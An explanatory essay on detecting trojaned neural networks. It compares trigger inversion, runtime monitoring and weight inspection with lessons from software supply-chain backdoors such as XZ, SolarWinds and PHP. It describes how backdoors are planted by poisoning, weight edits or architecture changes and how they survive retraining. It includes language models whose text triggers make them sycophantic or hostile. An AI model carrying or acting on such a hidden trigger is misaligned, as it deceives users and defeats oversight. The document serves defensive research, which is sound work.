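# Behavioral testing versus weight inspection for detecting trojaned neural networks

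## What a trojaned network is and how one can look for it

A trojaned neural network works normally until its input contains a pattern that an attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign or a few odd words in a prompt. It then gives the output the attacker wanted. Researchers also call the planted behavior a backdoor. Someone who receives such a network can run it and study what it does, or can inspect its weights, the millions or billions of learned numbers it consists of, without running it. Because a network has very little code, it isn't obvious that lessons from ordinary software apply to it. Experience with ordinary software has led many people to believe that hidden implants are found more often through odd behavior at run time than through reading code.

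### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Those learned numbers are the network's weights. An input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function φ to the result. In symbols, layer *i* turns the previous layer's output *a*ᵢ₋₁ into *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ). An image classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A language model outputs one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

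Training usually starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a large set of examples. Fine-tuning starts from weights that someone else has trained and adjusts them for a new task, using far less data and computing time. In both cases, a single weight rarely has an identifiable meaning.

### The stop sign

The standard example of a backdoor is the road-sign detector in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained it on 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, labeled as speed limits. The yellow square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target. The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies.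 It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits, a share called the attack success rate (ASR). Two other triggers, small pictures of a bomb and of a flower, had slightly higher success rates. The researchers then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the bomb. A buyer who could compare the network with a version trained without the backdoor might have become suspicious, but buyers normally don't have one.

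Gu and colleagues also looked inside their networks, providing a small amount of early evidence on weight inspection. When they plotted the first-layer weights of a toy classifier of handwritten digits, they saw filters devoted to the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign detector, but they did find groups of neurons near the end of the network that became active only when the trigger was present. They found these neurons by comparing the network's activity on triggered and clean images, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

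Text triggers work the same way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model that names the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city. When the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The backdoor leaves the model's accuracy on clean prompts unchanged at about 88%, and its attack success rate is close to 100%.

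A trigger can be a fixed string or a fact that the prompt conveys. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) covers one model that turns hostile at a particular marker word and another that does so when a biography in the prompt indicates that the user is a software engineer. The triggered behavior can also be harmless. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase, a trigger its makers planted during the first stage of training.

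An attacker has to keep the trigger rare. *TrojAI*, a program page from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes a hypothetical classifier that tells soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. If that patch appeared every day, users would soon notice the mistakes.

### Three routes into a network

Gu and colleagues used data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training examples so that the network learns to link the trigger to the target alongside its real task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the IARPA program, mentions successful attacks that poisoned as little as 0.005% of the data. An attacker who holds the trained network can also edit its weights directly. The remaining method is to alter the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers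 and connections.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared the three kinds of backdoor on image classifiers. When a user fine-tuned a backdoored classifier of German road signs on Belgian ones, the hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, the one from poisoned data faded slowly, and the architectural one remained. Only the architectural backdoor survived when the user retrained the network from scratch, and its trigger still reduced accuracy to chance. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the malicious route runs through the network's wiring, which retraining doesn't change.

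Code reading is best suited to this durable kind of backdoor because a network's architecture is defined in short, readable code. Most networks use a well-known published design, so a buyer can compare the two and ask about any difference. Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of their tests for that reason. In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) list software libraries and hardware as other hiding places, which conventional security also covers. A backdoor that exists only in the values of the weights is harder to find. Large networks usually have room for one because they have many more neurons than their task needs.

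### What the defender has

Most organizations pay a cloud service to train their large networks, or download a published model and fine-tune it. Jin and colleagues attribute the risk of trojans to this dependence on third parties. According to Gu and colleagues, buyers usually accept a model if its accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained their trojaned US sign detector on Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images but 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network retrained the same way from a model without the trojan scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively.

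The defender has the finished model but not its training data. They don't know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, what the trigger and target are. They may have a few clean inputs.

The defender may also have a reference model, a trusted network to compare with the suspect. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the defender can subtract the public weights from the suspect's to get Δ*W* = *W* − *W*_ref. This difference is what fine-tuning changed, and most of it is harmless. According to Reese and colleagues, networks trained from different random starting points end up with very different weights, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so anything odd in the difference is easier to spot. The defender can't do this subtraction for a network trained from scratch.

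### Why an ordinary test set fails

A test set contains the inputs the defender expects, which don't include the trigger. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and in some cases it was lower, so no accuracy threshold could separate the two.

Adding random guesses doesn't help much. Khilar puts the vocabulary of a small language model at about 50,000 tokens. A three-token trigger therefore has 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ candidates, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years. With the largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments, 151,665 tokens, it would take about 110,000 years. A nine-token trigger has about 2 × 10⁴² candidates even with the smaller vocabulary. The defender must also recognize the bad output, which is easy if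 the model starts to insult people but much harder if it only agrees with them too often.

The search is somewhat easier than the count suggests. Near-variants of a trigger often work too, so the defender may not need to find the exact string. More importantly, the defender can guide the search instead of trying strings blindly.

### Four ways of looking

Ordinary testing requires the fewest resources of any method. The defender runs the model on chosen inputs and checks the answers. This requires neither the weights nor any other model, so it works even when the defender can reach the model only over the internet, but it finds a trigger only by luck.

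Trigger inversion is a guided search for an input pattern that forces one particular output. Suppose the defender suspects that "speed limit" is the target. The defender adds a blank patch to a handful of clean images and runs the network. The network's gradients then give, for every pixel of the patch, the direction of change that would move the output closer to "speed limit". The defender nudges the patch in that direction and repeats. Written as an optimization problem, the search looks for the patch δ that minimizes

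average over *x* of *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), *t*) + λ·size(δ)

where *F*(*x* + δ) is the network's output on the patched image, *L* measures how far that output is from the target *t*, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The penalty matters because a big enough patch can turn any sign into a speed limit. A very small one that works on nearly every image is suspicious. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this type for image classifiers, runs the search for every class and compares the results. Text makes the search harder, because there is no such thing as nudging a word by one percent.

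The search produces a candidate trigger, which anyone can check by stamping it on fresh inputs and measuring the ASR. A working trigger shows that the model is vulnerable, which is stronger evidence than a suspicious score, but it doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. Clean networks also pick up shortcuts in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grass. A pattern that exploits such a shortcut can look just like an implanted trigger, and they call these weaknesses natural trojans.

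Runtime monitoring tries to detect a trojan when an attacker activates it. The defender deploys the model and watches its outputs or internal activations for signs that an input is having an abnormal effect. They can watch outputs without access to the weights, but need control over the running model to watch activations. Monitoring usually requires some clean inputs to show what normal behavior looks like, but often doesn't need other models.

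Some monitors also recover the trigger, since a triggered input contains it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one such method for models that fill in gaps in a text instead of writing it from left to right. The method gives every input token a suspicion score. If the highest score passes a threshold, the method flags the input and takes that token's position as the location of the suspected trigger. Other monitors raise an alarm without identifying the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment it fires as different problems. The drawback of monitoring is that a monitor has nothing to detect until the first triggered input arrives, and must then act before the output does any damage.

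In weight inspection, the defender examines the suspect model's stored weights without running the model. The defender computes statistics such as the weights' averages, extremes and the sizes of the main patterns in each layer, then checks whether they look like those of a clean network. For comparison, the defender usually needs other models, either a collection labeled clean or trojaned to train a second program to tell them apart, or a reference model whose weights can be subtracted. After this preparation, checking another model is quick, but Reese and colleagues point out that the result is normally a probability and doesn't identify the trigger. Khilar's method is an exception. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to it, relative to a few clean fine-tuned models. In the Peru example, the top-ranked token was "ledger".

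| Method | Runs the suspect model? | Needs its weights? | Needs other models? | Produces the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Yes | No | No | Only by luck |
| Trigger inversion | Yes | Usually, for the gradients | Not for the search itself | Yes, as a candidate to check |
| Runtime monitoring | Yes, on real inputs | Only for watching activations | Usually not | Sometimes, once it has appeared |
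| Weight inspection | No | Yes | Usually | Rarely |

Trigger inversion is hard to place in a comparison of behavioral testing with weight inspection. Most versions need the complete weights to compute gradients back through every layer, which a defender with only a chat window can't do. But the defender uses the weights only to guide the search for a trigger. The evidence against the model is its misbehavior on an actual input, and in that respect trigger inversion is a form of behavioral testing. So even if it beats weight inspection in an experiment, defenders may need access to the weights just as much.

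### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each model a score for how suspicious it looks. Researchers usually evaluate these scores with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three clean models the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three trojaned models 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the nine possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, the trojaned model scores higher in all but one (0.4 and 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

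ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The IARPA program began with a different measure, cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Reese and colleagues write that teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities, for instance by never giving a score too close to 0 or 1, even when their detectors already told the models apart fairly well. The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure.

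Even when a detector has a high ROC-AUC, the defender must still choose a cutoff for flagging models. In the small example, a cutoff of 0.35 catches all three trojaned models but raises one false alarm, while a cutoff of 0.65 raises no false alarms but misses one trojaned model.

How much false alarms matter depends on how common trojaned models are. About half of the models in the IARPA tests contained a trojan. Outside the laboratory the share is unknown and could be very small, because Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently being found in deployed models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of trojaned models while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it will raise about 50 false alarms and at most one true one. Scores alone would not help a defender much in sorting through these alarms. A suspected trigger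 phrase to test on each flagged model would be much more useful.

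## How hidden implants in ordinary software were found

A few well-known cases are the basis for the belief that odd behavior exposes more hidden implants than code reading does. They are supply chain attacks, which Russ Cox (2026), in *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, defines as "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery". Most of the people who found these implants, or their employers, have described the discovery, and their accounts don't always match the popular story.

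### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression package that many Linux systems depend on. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan did diligent, useful work on the project for over two years and eventually became a maintainer. In late February 2024, this person released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a computer remotely over SSH. By itself, sshd does not use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions modify it in a way that loads liblzma, a library from the XZ package.

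Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, exposed the backdoor about five weeks later, on March 29. In a comment that day under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he explained that he had been measuring a very small difference in PostgreSQL's speed. He had reduced other activity on his machine as much as possible, yet sshd kept using a surprising amount of processor time. Bots on the internet were trying to log in with wrong usernames, as they do on most connected machines, and sshd should have needed almost no processor time to reject them. Freund was not logging in himself, contrary to the popular story that he noticed his logins took half a second too long.

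Freund ran a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. It traced the activity to liblzma but, unusually, couldn't identify the functions responsible. He then remembered that a few weeks earlier, after a routine software update, a memory checker called valgrind had issued an odd warning during his automated PostgreSQL tests, and he hadn't pursued it.

Freund measured the half-second delay later, as he explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). His public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), lists the times for a failed login as 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The backdoor switched itself off when sshd started in an unusual way or when certain debugging tools were present. By timing sshd, Freund could tell whether the backdoor was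 active without attaching a debugger.

The report also explains the delay. To take control of logins, the backdoor had to redirect a function that sshd uses to check keys. It found this function by searching tables of function names in memory, a slow search that ran every time sshd started, whether or not the attacker ever connected. Even printing sshd's help text took about half a second instead of a hundredth of a second. The memory warnings appeared because the backdoor's code assumed a memory layout that some systems didn't have. The attacker tried to work around these errors in the next release, in early March, so one of the two symptoms was already disappearing when Freund investigated.

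The backdoor would have been hard to find by reading the project's public code. Most of it was there, but scrambled inside two compressed files that were supposedly for testing. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies from which distributions build their software. A careful reader might still have wondered why no test used the two files. Freund suspected Debian at first, because a library built from the public repository was clean. He became certain that something was badly wrong when he saw the build process produce the same file more than once with different contents, and one compiled file come out about 50 KB larger than before.

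He has never claimed that this was a dependable way to catch a backdoor. He said on the podcast that a web browser running on the same machine would have hidden the bursts of activity, and that he had turned off a processor feature that would have shortened them. In NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024), he described his first reaction as "annoyance", because he was trying to do something else.

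### SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds case, the odd behavior came from the intruders rather than from the software they had tampered with. SolarWinds sells Orion, a platform for managing computer networks. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers downloaded Orion updates containing an implant now known as SUNBURST. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, described the attack at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The attackers had left Orion's source code alone and changed the build process, the automated steps that turn source code into the program customers install. They ran a trial with harmless code in October 2019, and the first update with the implant went out in March 2020.

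FireEye was itself a customer and a victim. Mandia's written testimony to the House, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021), begins the story in late November 2020 with an alert about an employee's account. Someone had registered a second phone to receive the codes that FireEye requires at login. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff investigated this one and learned that the employee hadn't registered a new phone and that an outsider had access to the network.

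FireEye still didn't know how the intruder had got in. About 100 people worked on the investigation, and only after exhausting nearly every other lead did they turn to a server running Orion, which held the earliest evidence of the intrusion. Customers receive Orion as a compiled program, so FireEye had to translate it back into something people could read. Mandia told the Senate hearing that the update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and that there were more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor carries out, to read. They found the implant there, in what he called "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12, nine months after the first infected update.

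SolarWinds does not clearly favor either behavioral testing or inspection, because an anomaly revealed the intruder but people found the implant by reading code. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* covers Mandia's testimony that the attackers had been in the network for "several months" before the anomaly revealed them, though only for a few hours at a time.

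Others had seen signs of the attack earlier. On September 29, 2020, security staff at Palo Alto Networks saw their own server running SolarWinds' Orion software look up a domain that the attackers used. Six days later the server downloaded a new program, and a monitoring tool blocked it because of its behavior. The staff isolated the server, investigated and notified SolarWinds. They concluded that the attack had failed and was an isolated incident. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that it believes may have involved the implant. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, and none of them found the cause.

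### Juniper ScreenOS and PHP

Reading the code came first in two other cases. On December 17, 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. In *Important Juniper Security Announcement* (2015), Bob Worrall, the company's chief information officer, attributed the discovery to "a recent internal code review". This is the company's own account, but the paragraph about the discovery leaves out who read the code and what prompted the review. If a customer's complaint prompted it, the case would look more like SolarWinds.

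Rapid7 (2015) described two separate backdoors. One let an attacker log in to a firewall as an administrator, and the other let an eavesdropper decrypt the private traffic passing through it. A quick search found about 26,000 NetScreen devices that accepted SSH connections from the internet. The earliest unauthorized code had shipped in September 2012 (Caudill, 2015). Juniper had the source code and employed people who understood it, but didn't notice the unauthorized code for more than three years.

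The implant in PHP was found within hours. PHP is a programming language that many websites run on, and its developers keep the source code in a shared repository where every change, or commit, is visible. On March 28, 2021, a commit described as "Fix typo" appeared there under the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf. The 11 lines it added, which PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reproduces, let anyone run code of their choice on a web server by sending a request with a misspelled header, "User-Agentt", that contained the word "zerodium".

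PHP.Watch credits the maintainer Nikita Popov with spotting the backdoor commit to PHP. WeLiveSecurity (2021), which gives a fuller account, says three other contributors, Markus Staab, Michael Voříšek and Jake Birchall, noticed it first. Voříšek asked what the new code was for, and Birchall replied with a one-sentence description of the backdoor. Popov said that "they" had noticed the commit in a routine review of recent changes, which fits the second account better. Popov removed the code. About seven hours later the attacker put it back, this time under Popov's name, as Popov reported in *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021). Another maintainer removed it again, and no PHP release ever contained it.

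Reviewers caught the code easily because the attacker had made little effort to hide it. It even included a note that someone had sold it to Zerodium, a company that buys software exploits, though Zerodium's chief executive denied any involvement. The only real disguise was a false author name, and the reviewers read the code despite it.

### How well the cases support the claim

Only Freund's discovery fits the usual lesson well, and even he had to take the software apart to learn what he had found. In the SolarWinds case the two kinds of evidence served different purposes, and in the other two cases the companies and developers involved say the implant was found by reading the code. The quickest and slowest discoveries both came from reading code. Four cases are too few to show which method finds more implants, especially when they are remembered for being dramatic.

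That selection probably favors runtime evidence. When reviewers stop a bad change before release, nobody gets hurt and there is little to report. Freund said on the podcast that developers had caught a few other attempted backdoors over the years, earlier in the process than the XZ one. None of those is nearly as famous. Undiscovered implants are missing from any such record, and Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher who appeared on the podcast with Freund, wondered how many there were.

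The cases are more useful for showing what each method needs in order to work. Odd behavior at run time is a good way to find an implant under these conditions:

- The implant runs before anyone uses it. The XZ backdoor did its slow search at every start of sshd, and the Orion server at Palo Alto Networks contacted the attackers' domain days before the attempted break-in. The PHP backdoor would have done nothing noticeable until a request arrived with the right misspelled header, which no ordinary visitor sends. FireEye's alert is the exception, because it came from the attackers' use of their access. Evidence of that kind arrives after the break-in.
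- It has a side effect that people can observe. For XZ these were the processor time and the memory errors. The ScreenOS backdoor for decrypting traffic is a contrasting case: an eavesdropper only has to listen, so its use need not cause anything unusual on the firewall.
- Someone knows what normal behavior looks like. Freund's idle machine should have used almost no processor time, so a short burst stood out. FireEye could ask whether a particular employee had a new phone.
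- Someone follows up until they have found the cause. Palo Alto Networks had good evidence in early October, and SolarWinds and two security companies looked into another incident without finding the implant. Freund kept going, although several times he thought he had found an innocent explanation.

Reading the code works best under a different set of conditions:

- The change is small. The PHP reviewers had 11 new lines in front of them. FireEye found its implant among more than a million, but it had a large team of experienced investigators and a strong reason to suspect that one server.
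- The reader has an earlier version to compare with. PHP's repository shows each commit as a list of added and removed lines, so nobody had to search the whole program. Comparison may also have helped outsiders with ScreenOS. Rapid7 reported that an employee of the security company Fox-IT claimed to have identified the login backdoor's password in six hours, shortly after Juniper's announcement. By then Juniper had released corrected versions that anyone could set beside the old ones.
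- The reader knows the language. Birchall could explain the PHP code in a sentence. Far fewer people can read assembly code, and Mandia stressed how specialized that skill is.
- The code they read is the code that runs. Reviewers at SolarWinds could have read Orion's source code perfectly and found nothing, since the attackers added the implant during the build. The public XZ repository likewise lacked the script that activated the backdoor.

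## Experiments on reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

A trojaned image classifier resembles the PHP backdoor more than the XZ one because it does nothing unusual until it receives the right input. A defender who waits for odd behavior will therefore usually see none before the attack. Trigger inversion, a method developed mainly on image classifiers, addresses this problem by constructing an input that activates the trojan.

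### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) builds on the idea that training a backdoor into a network creates a shortcut into the target class. The network has to learn to assign any image containing the trigger to that class, whatever else the image shows. Normally, a pattern that makes the network label any image "speed limit" has to be large, because it must outweigh everything in the image that points to the right answer. If "speed limit" is the backdoor's target, the pattern never needs to be larger than the trigger. Attackers who want to avoid notice will probably choose a small trigger, so the target class should need a much smaller pattern than the other classes.

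Neural Cleanse measures how small a pattern each class needs. For a class *t*, it searches for a pattern *d*, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The altered image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*d*

and the search looks for the *m* and *d* that minimize

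loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ·|*m*|

over a set of clean images *x*, where *f* is the network. This is the general formula for trigger inversion, with |*m*|, the sum of the mask's values, as the measure of size. It is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The search adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern becomes as small as possible while still turning more than 99% of the images into class *t*.

After repeating this for every class, the defender has a list of mask sizes and looks for one that is unusually small. Neural Cleanse scores each class with

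anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes with mask sizes 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112. The median is 101. The distances from it are 81, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 11, and their median is 6.5. The first class therefore scores 81 / (1.4826 × 6.5) ≈ 8.4, and Neural Cleanse flags it. The class with a mask size of 90 scores only 1.1. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would separate these two classes less clearly, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. The first class would be only 2.9 standard deviations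 from the mean, and no value in a set of ten can be more than 3 away.

The method compares each class with the other nine in the same network, so the defender doesn't need a reference model to know what is normal. This only works if most of the classes are clean.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks. They made four by poisoning 10 to 20% of the training data, with a white square as the trigger that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition networks from another research group, whose triggers covered 7% of the image and were designed to activate particular neurons strongly. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The table gives trigger sizes in pixels, measured by the sum of the mask.

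| Network | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Clean classes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| German road signs | 43 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

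In the last two networks, the reconstructed trigger was far smaller than the original, looked different and appeared in another part of the image, but it still exploited the same backdoor. When the researchers briefly retrained each of the six networks to give correct answers on images with the reconstructed trigger, the original trigger's success rate fell to at most 6.7%.

The differences matter more when a defender wants to recognize attacks as they happen. Wang, Yao and colleagues built a filter that compares the neurons an input activates with those the reconstructed trigger activates. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the four networks they had trojaned themselves, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two from the other group.

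These were good results for 2019, but six trojaned networks are a small sample, and all six had a fixed patch as the trigger. The method was also slow. It took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours in total, and up to 17 days on the largest networks. The researchers cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

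### Better guidance for the search

Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern, and its result can depend on which one. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, trained a backdoor into a classifier so that a yellow rectangle made it label any picture "airplane". When they ran Neural Cleanse on the airplane class, it found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a pattern resembling a wing the other 40%. The wing also makes the network classify pictures as "airplane", but it is about as large as the patterns for clean classes, so Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor.

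Neural Cleanse also needed many clean images, but many published models come with only a handful of sample images. Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with triggers that covered 6% of the image. It detected about 67% of the backdoors when given all 50,000 training images, and 20% when given one image per class.

ABS, short for artificial brain stimulation, uses the network's neurons to decide where to search for a trigger. The defender runs the network on a clean image, then varies one neuron's value while keeping the others in its layer fixed, and watches the class scores. In the ABS paper's example, a neuron has the value 20 on a clean image, and raising it to about 70 sharply increases the score for "car". In a clean network, a high score for a class usually depends on several neurons together. A backdoor has to work on every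 image, so a single neuron can be enough to raise the score regardless of what the others do. ABS can therefore work with one image per class.

Neurons that respond to ordinary features sometimes have a similar effect. ABS therefore takes the ten most suspicious neurons and tries to construct a trigger for each that increases the neuron's activation while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible. This is often impossible for an ordinary neuron, because the parts of an image that activate it also activate others. Finally, ABS adds the trigger to images that the search didn't use and bases its verdict on how many of them change to the target class.

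Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks. The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of the images in every group of trojaned networks except the road-sign detector from *BadNets* with the bomb as its trigger, where the rate was 77%. The rate for the clean version of that detector was only 5%. The gap was narrower on CIFAR-10, where the best "trigger" for a clean network worked on 80% of images. Liu and colleagues report these success rates instead of verdicts at a fixed cutoff, so they don't give an overall false-alarm rate.

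They also scanned 30 models from a public collection and found suspicious behavior in at least one, which may have been a natural trojan.

Searching for several different triggers per class can also reduce the role of luck. TopoTrigger, one of the methods Reese and colleagues describe, does this and favors patterns that form a few connected pieces over scattered dots. It then passes the candidates' shapes, colors and success rates to a second network, which classifies the model as clean or trojaned. The second network needs labeled examples of clean and trojaned models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number. This is a disadvantage compared with Neural Cleanse, which needs no other models.

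K-Arm reduces the time spent searching every class to the end. It searches one class briefly, then chooses which class to search next. It favors classes whose patterns are already small or shrinking quickly, because an implanted trigger is usually easier to find than a natural one. The choice is partly random, so a class with poor early results can still be searched again. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm needs 62 to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS, with slightly better accuracy.

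In one network from the IARPA program, the pattern for the real target class was larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round of the search, and it stood out only later. Early stopping in Neural Cleanse could miss a target like this in a network with hundreds of classes.

A later comparison was less favorable to K-Arm. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that K-Arm averaged 65.9% accuracy across five image datasets, ranging from 58.3% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to 72% on German road signs. Two other detectors, MM-BD and UMD, averaged 76.3% and 73.4%. The paper introduces a competing detector, and researchers have little incentive to tune a rival's method carefully, even though Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion needs careful tuning to produce meaningful patterns. Still, 65.9% is far too low for a defender to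 rely on.

### Triggers that are not patches

A photo filter can also be a trigger. Liu and colleagues trained backdoors that responded to two Instagram filters, one that makes a picture yellowish and one that makes it black and white with a bluish tint. A filter changes nearly every pixel, and by different amounts in each picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. ABS can instead search for a simple transformation of the whole image that computes each new pixel from the old one and from the highest, lowest and average values around it. The transformations it found worked on at least 90% of images in the networks with filter backdoors. Liu and colleagues left more complex transformations to future work.

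Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, argued that earlier methods were wrong to look for regularities in pixel values. Two pictures with the same filter may share few pixel values, but they must produce something in common inside the network for it to recognize the trigger. Their method, FeatureRE, looks for this common part. If we treat a layer's activations as coordinates in a space, those of triggered images lie close to a hyperplane, a flat slice of that space. They have nearly the same value along some directions but still vary along others with what the picture shows. FeatureRE searches for a change to the input that moves clean images onto such a slice and makes the network choose the target class. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE, in tests that included both patches and triggers that slightly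 warp the image.

UNICORN extends the formula used by Neural Cleanse. It converts the image into another representation, replaces part of it there and converts the result back:

*x*′ = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*)·φ(*x*) + *m*·*d*)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the original formula. If φ breaks the image into frequencies, a small mask can describe a faint ripple across the whole picture. UNICORN searches for φ, *m* and *d* at the same time and requires the trigger's effect on the network's activations to be separable from the effect of the ordinary content.

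Reese and colleagues report that the triggers UNICORN reconstructed worked on 95.6% of images on average, across eight kinds of attack. That figure measures how well UNICORN can exploit an existing backdoor, not how well it tells trojaned networks from clean ones. Telling them apart is harder when the search has more freedom, because it can then more easily find a transformation that fools a clean network.

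### Object detectors

An object detector, such as the road-sign network in *BadNets*, finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and labels it. A backdoor can change a label, make an object disappear, add one that isn't there or move a box. The defender doesn't know which kind of object the attack affects, what it turns into, where the trigger has to be or which box will change. SSD, a common type of detector, generates 8,732 candidate boxes for every image and shows about eight of them on average. Searching all the combinations with existing methods took about 50 hours per model.

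Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also pointed out in *Django* that existing methods assumed the trigger affects every example equally, whereas in object detection its effect can vary. A search that weights all examples and bounding boxes equally will spend much of its effort on ones the trigger barely affects.

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes the search manageable by narrowing it in stages. It first puts random patches on or near objects and records which wrong labels gain the most, because in a trojaned network even a patch that isn't the trigger often shifts predictions for the victim class toward the target. It keeps the five most suspicious pairs of victim and target. For each pair, it searches for a patch that changes all the boxes near the victim object, then gradually concentrates on the boxes that respond. Because most triggers for object detectors are physical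 patches, it also restricts the shape to polygons, which avoids scattered patterns that would never activate a backdoor trained to recognize one particular shape.

In its final step, ODSCAN accepts a reconstructed trigger only if it works on at least 60% of images and the network assigns the false label a confidence of at least 80%. The confidence threshold is needed because some patches fool clean object detectors more than half the time, but usually with lower confidence.

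The researchers evaluated ODSCAN on 594 models from the IARPA program, 304 clean and 290 trojaned. They report an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods they adapted from image classification. In a direct comparison with older trigger searches, ODSCAN detected 95% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones, while Neural Cleanse detected 35% and wrongly flagged 20%. An ODSCAN scan took a few minutes, compared with 50 hours for the older methods.

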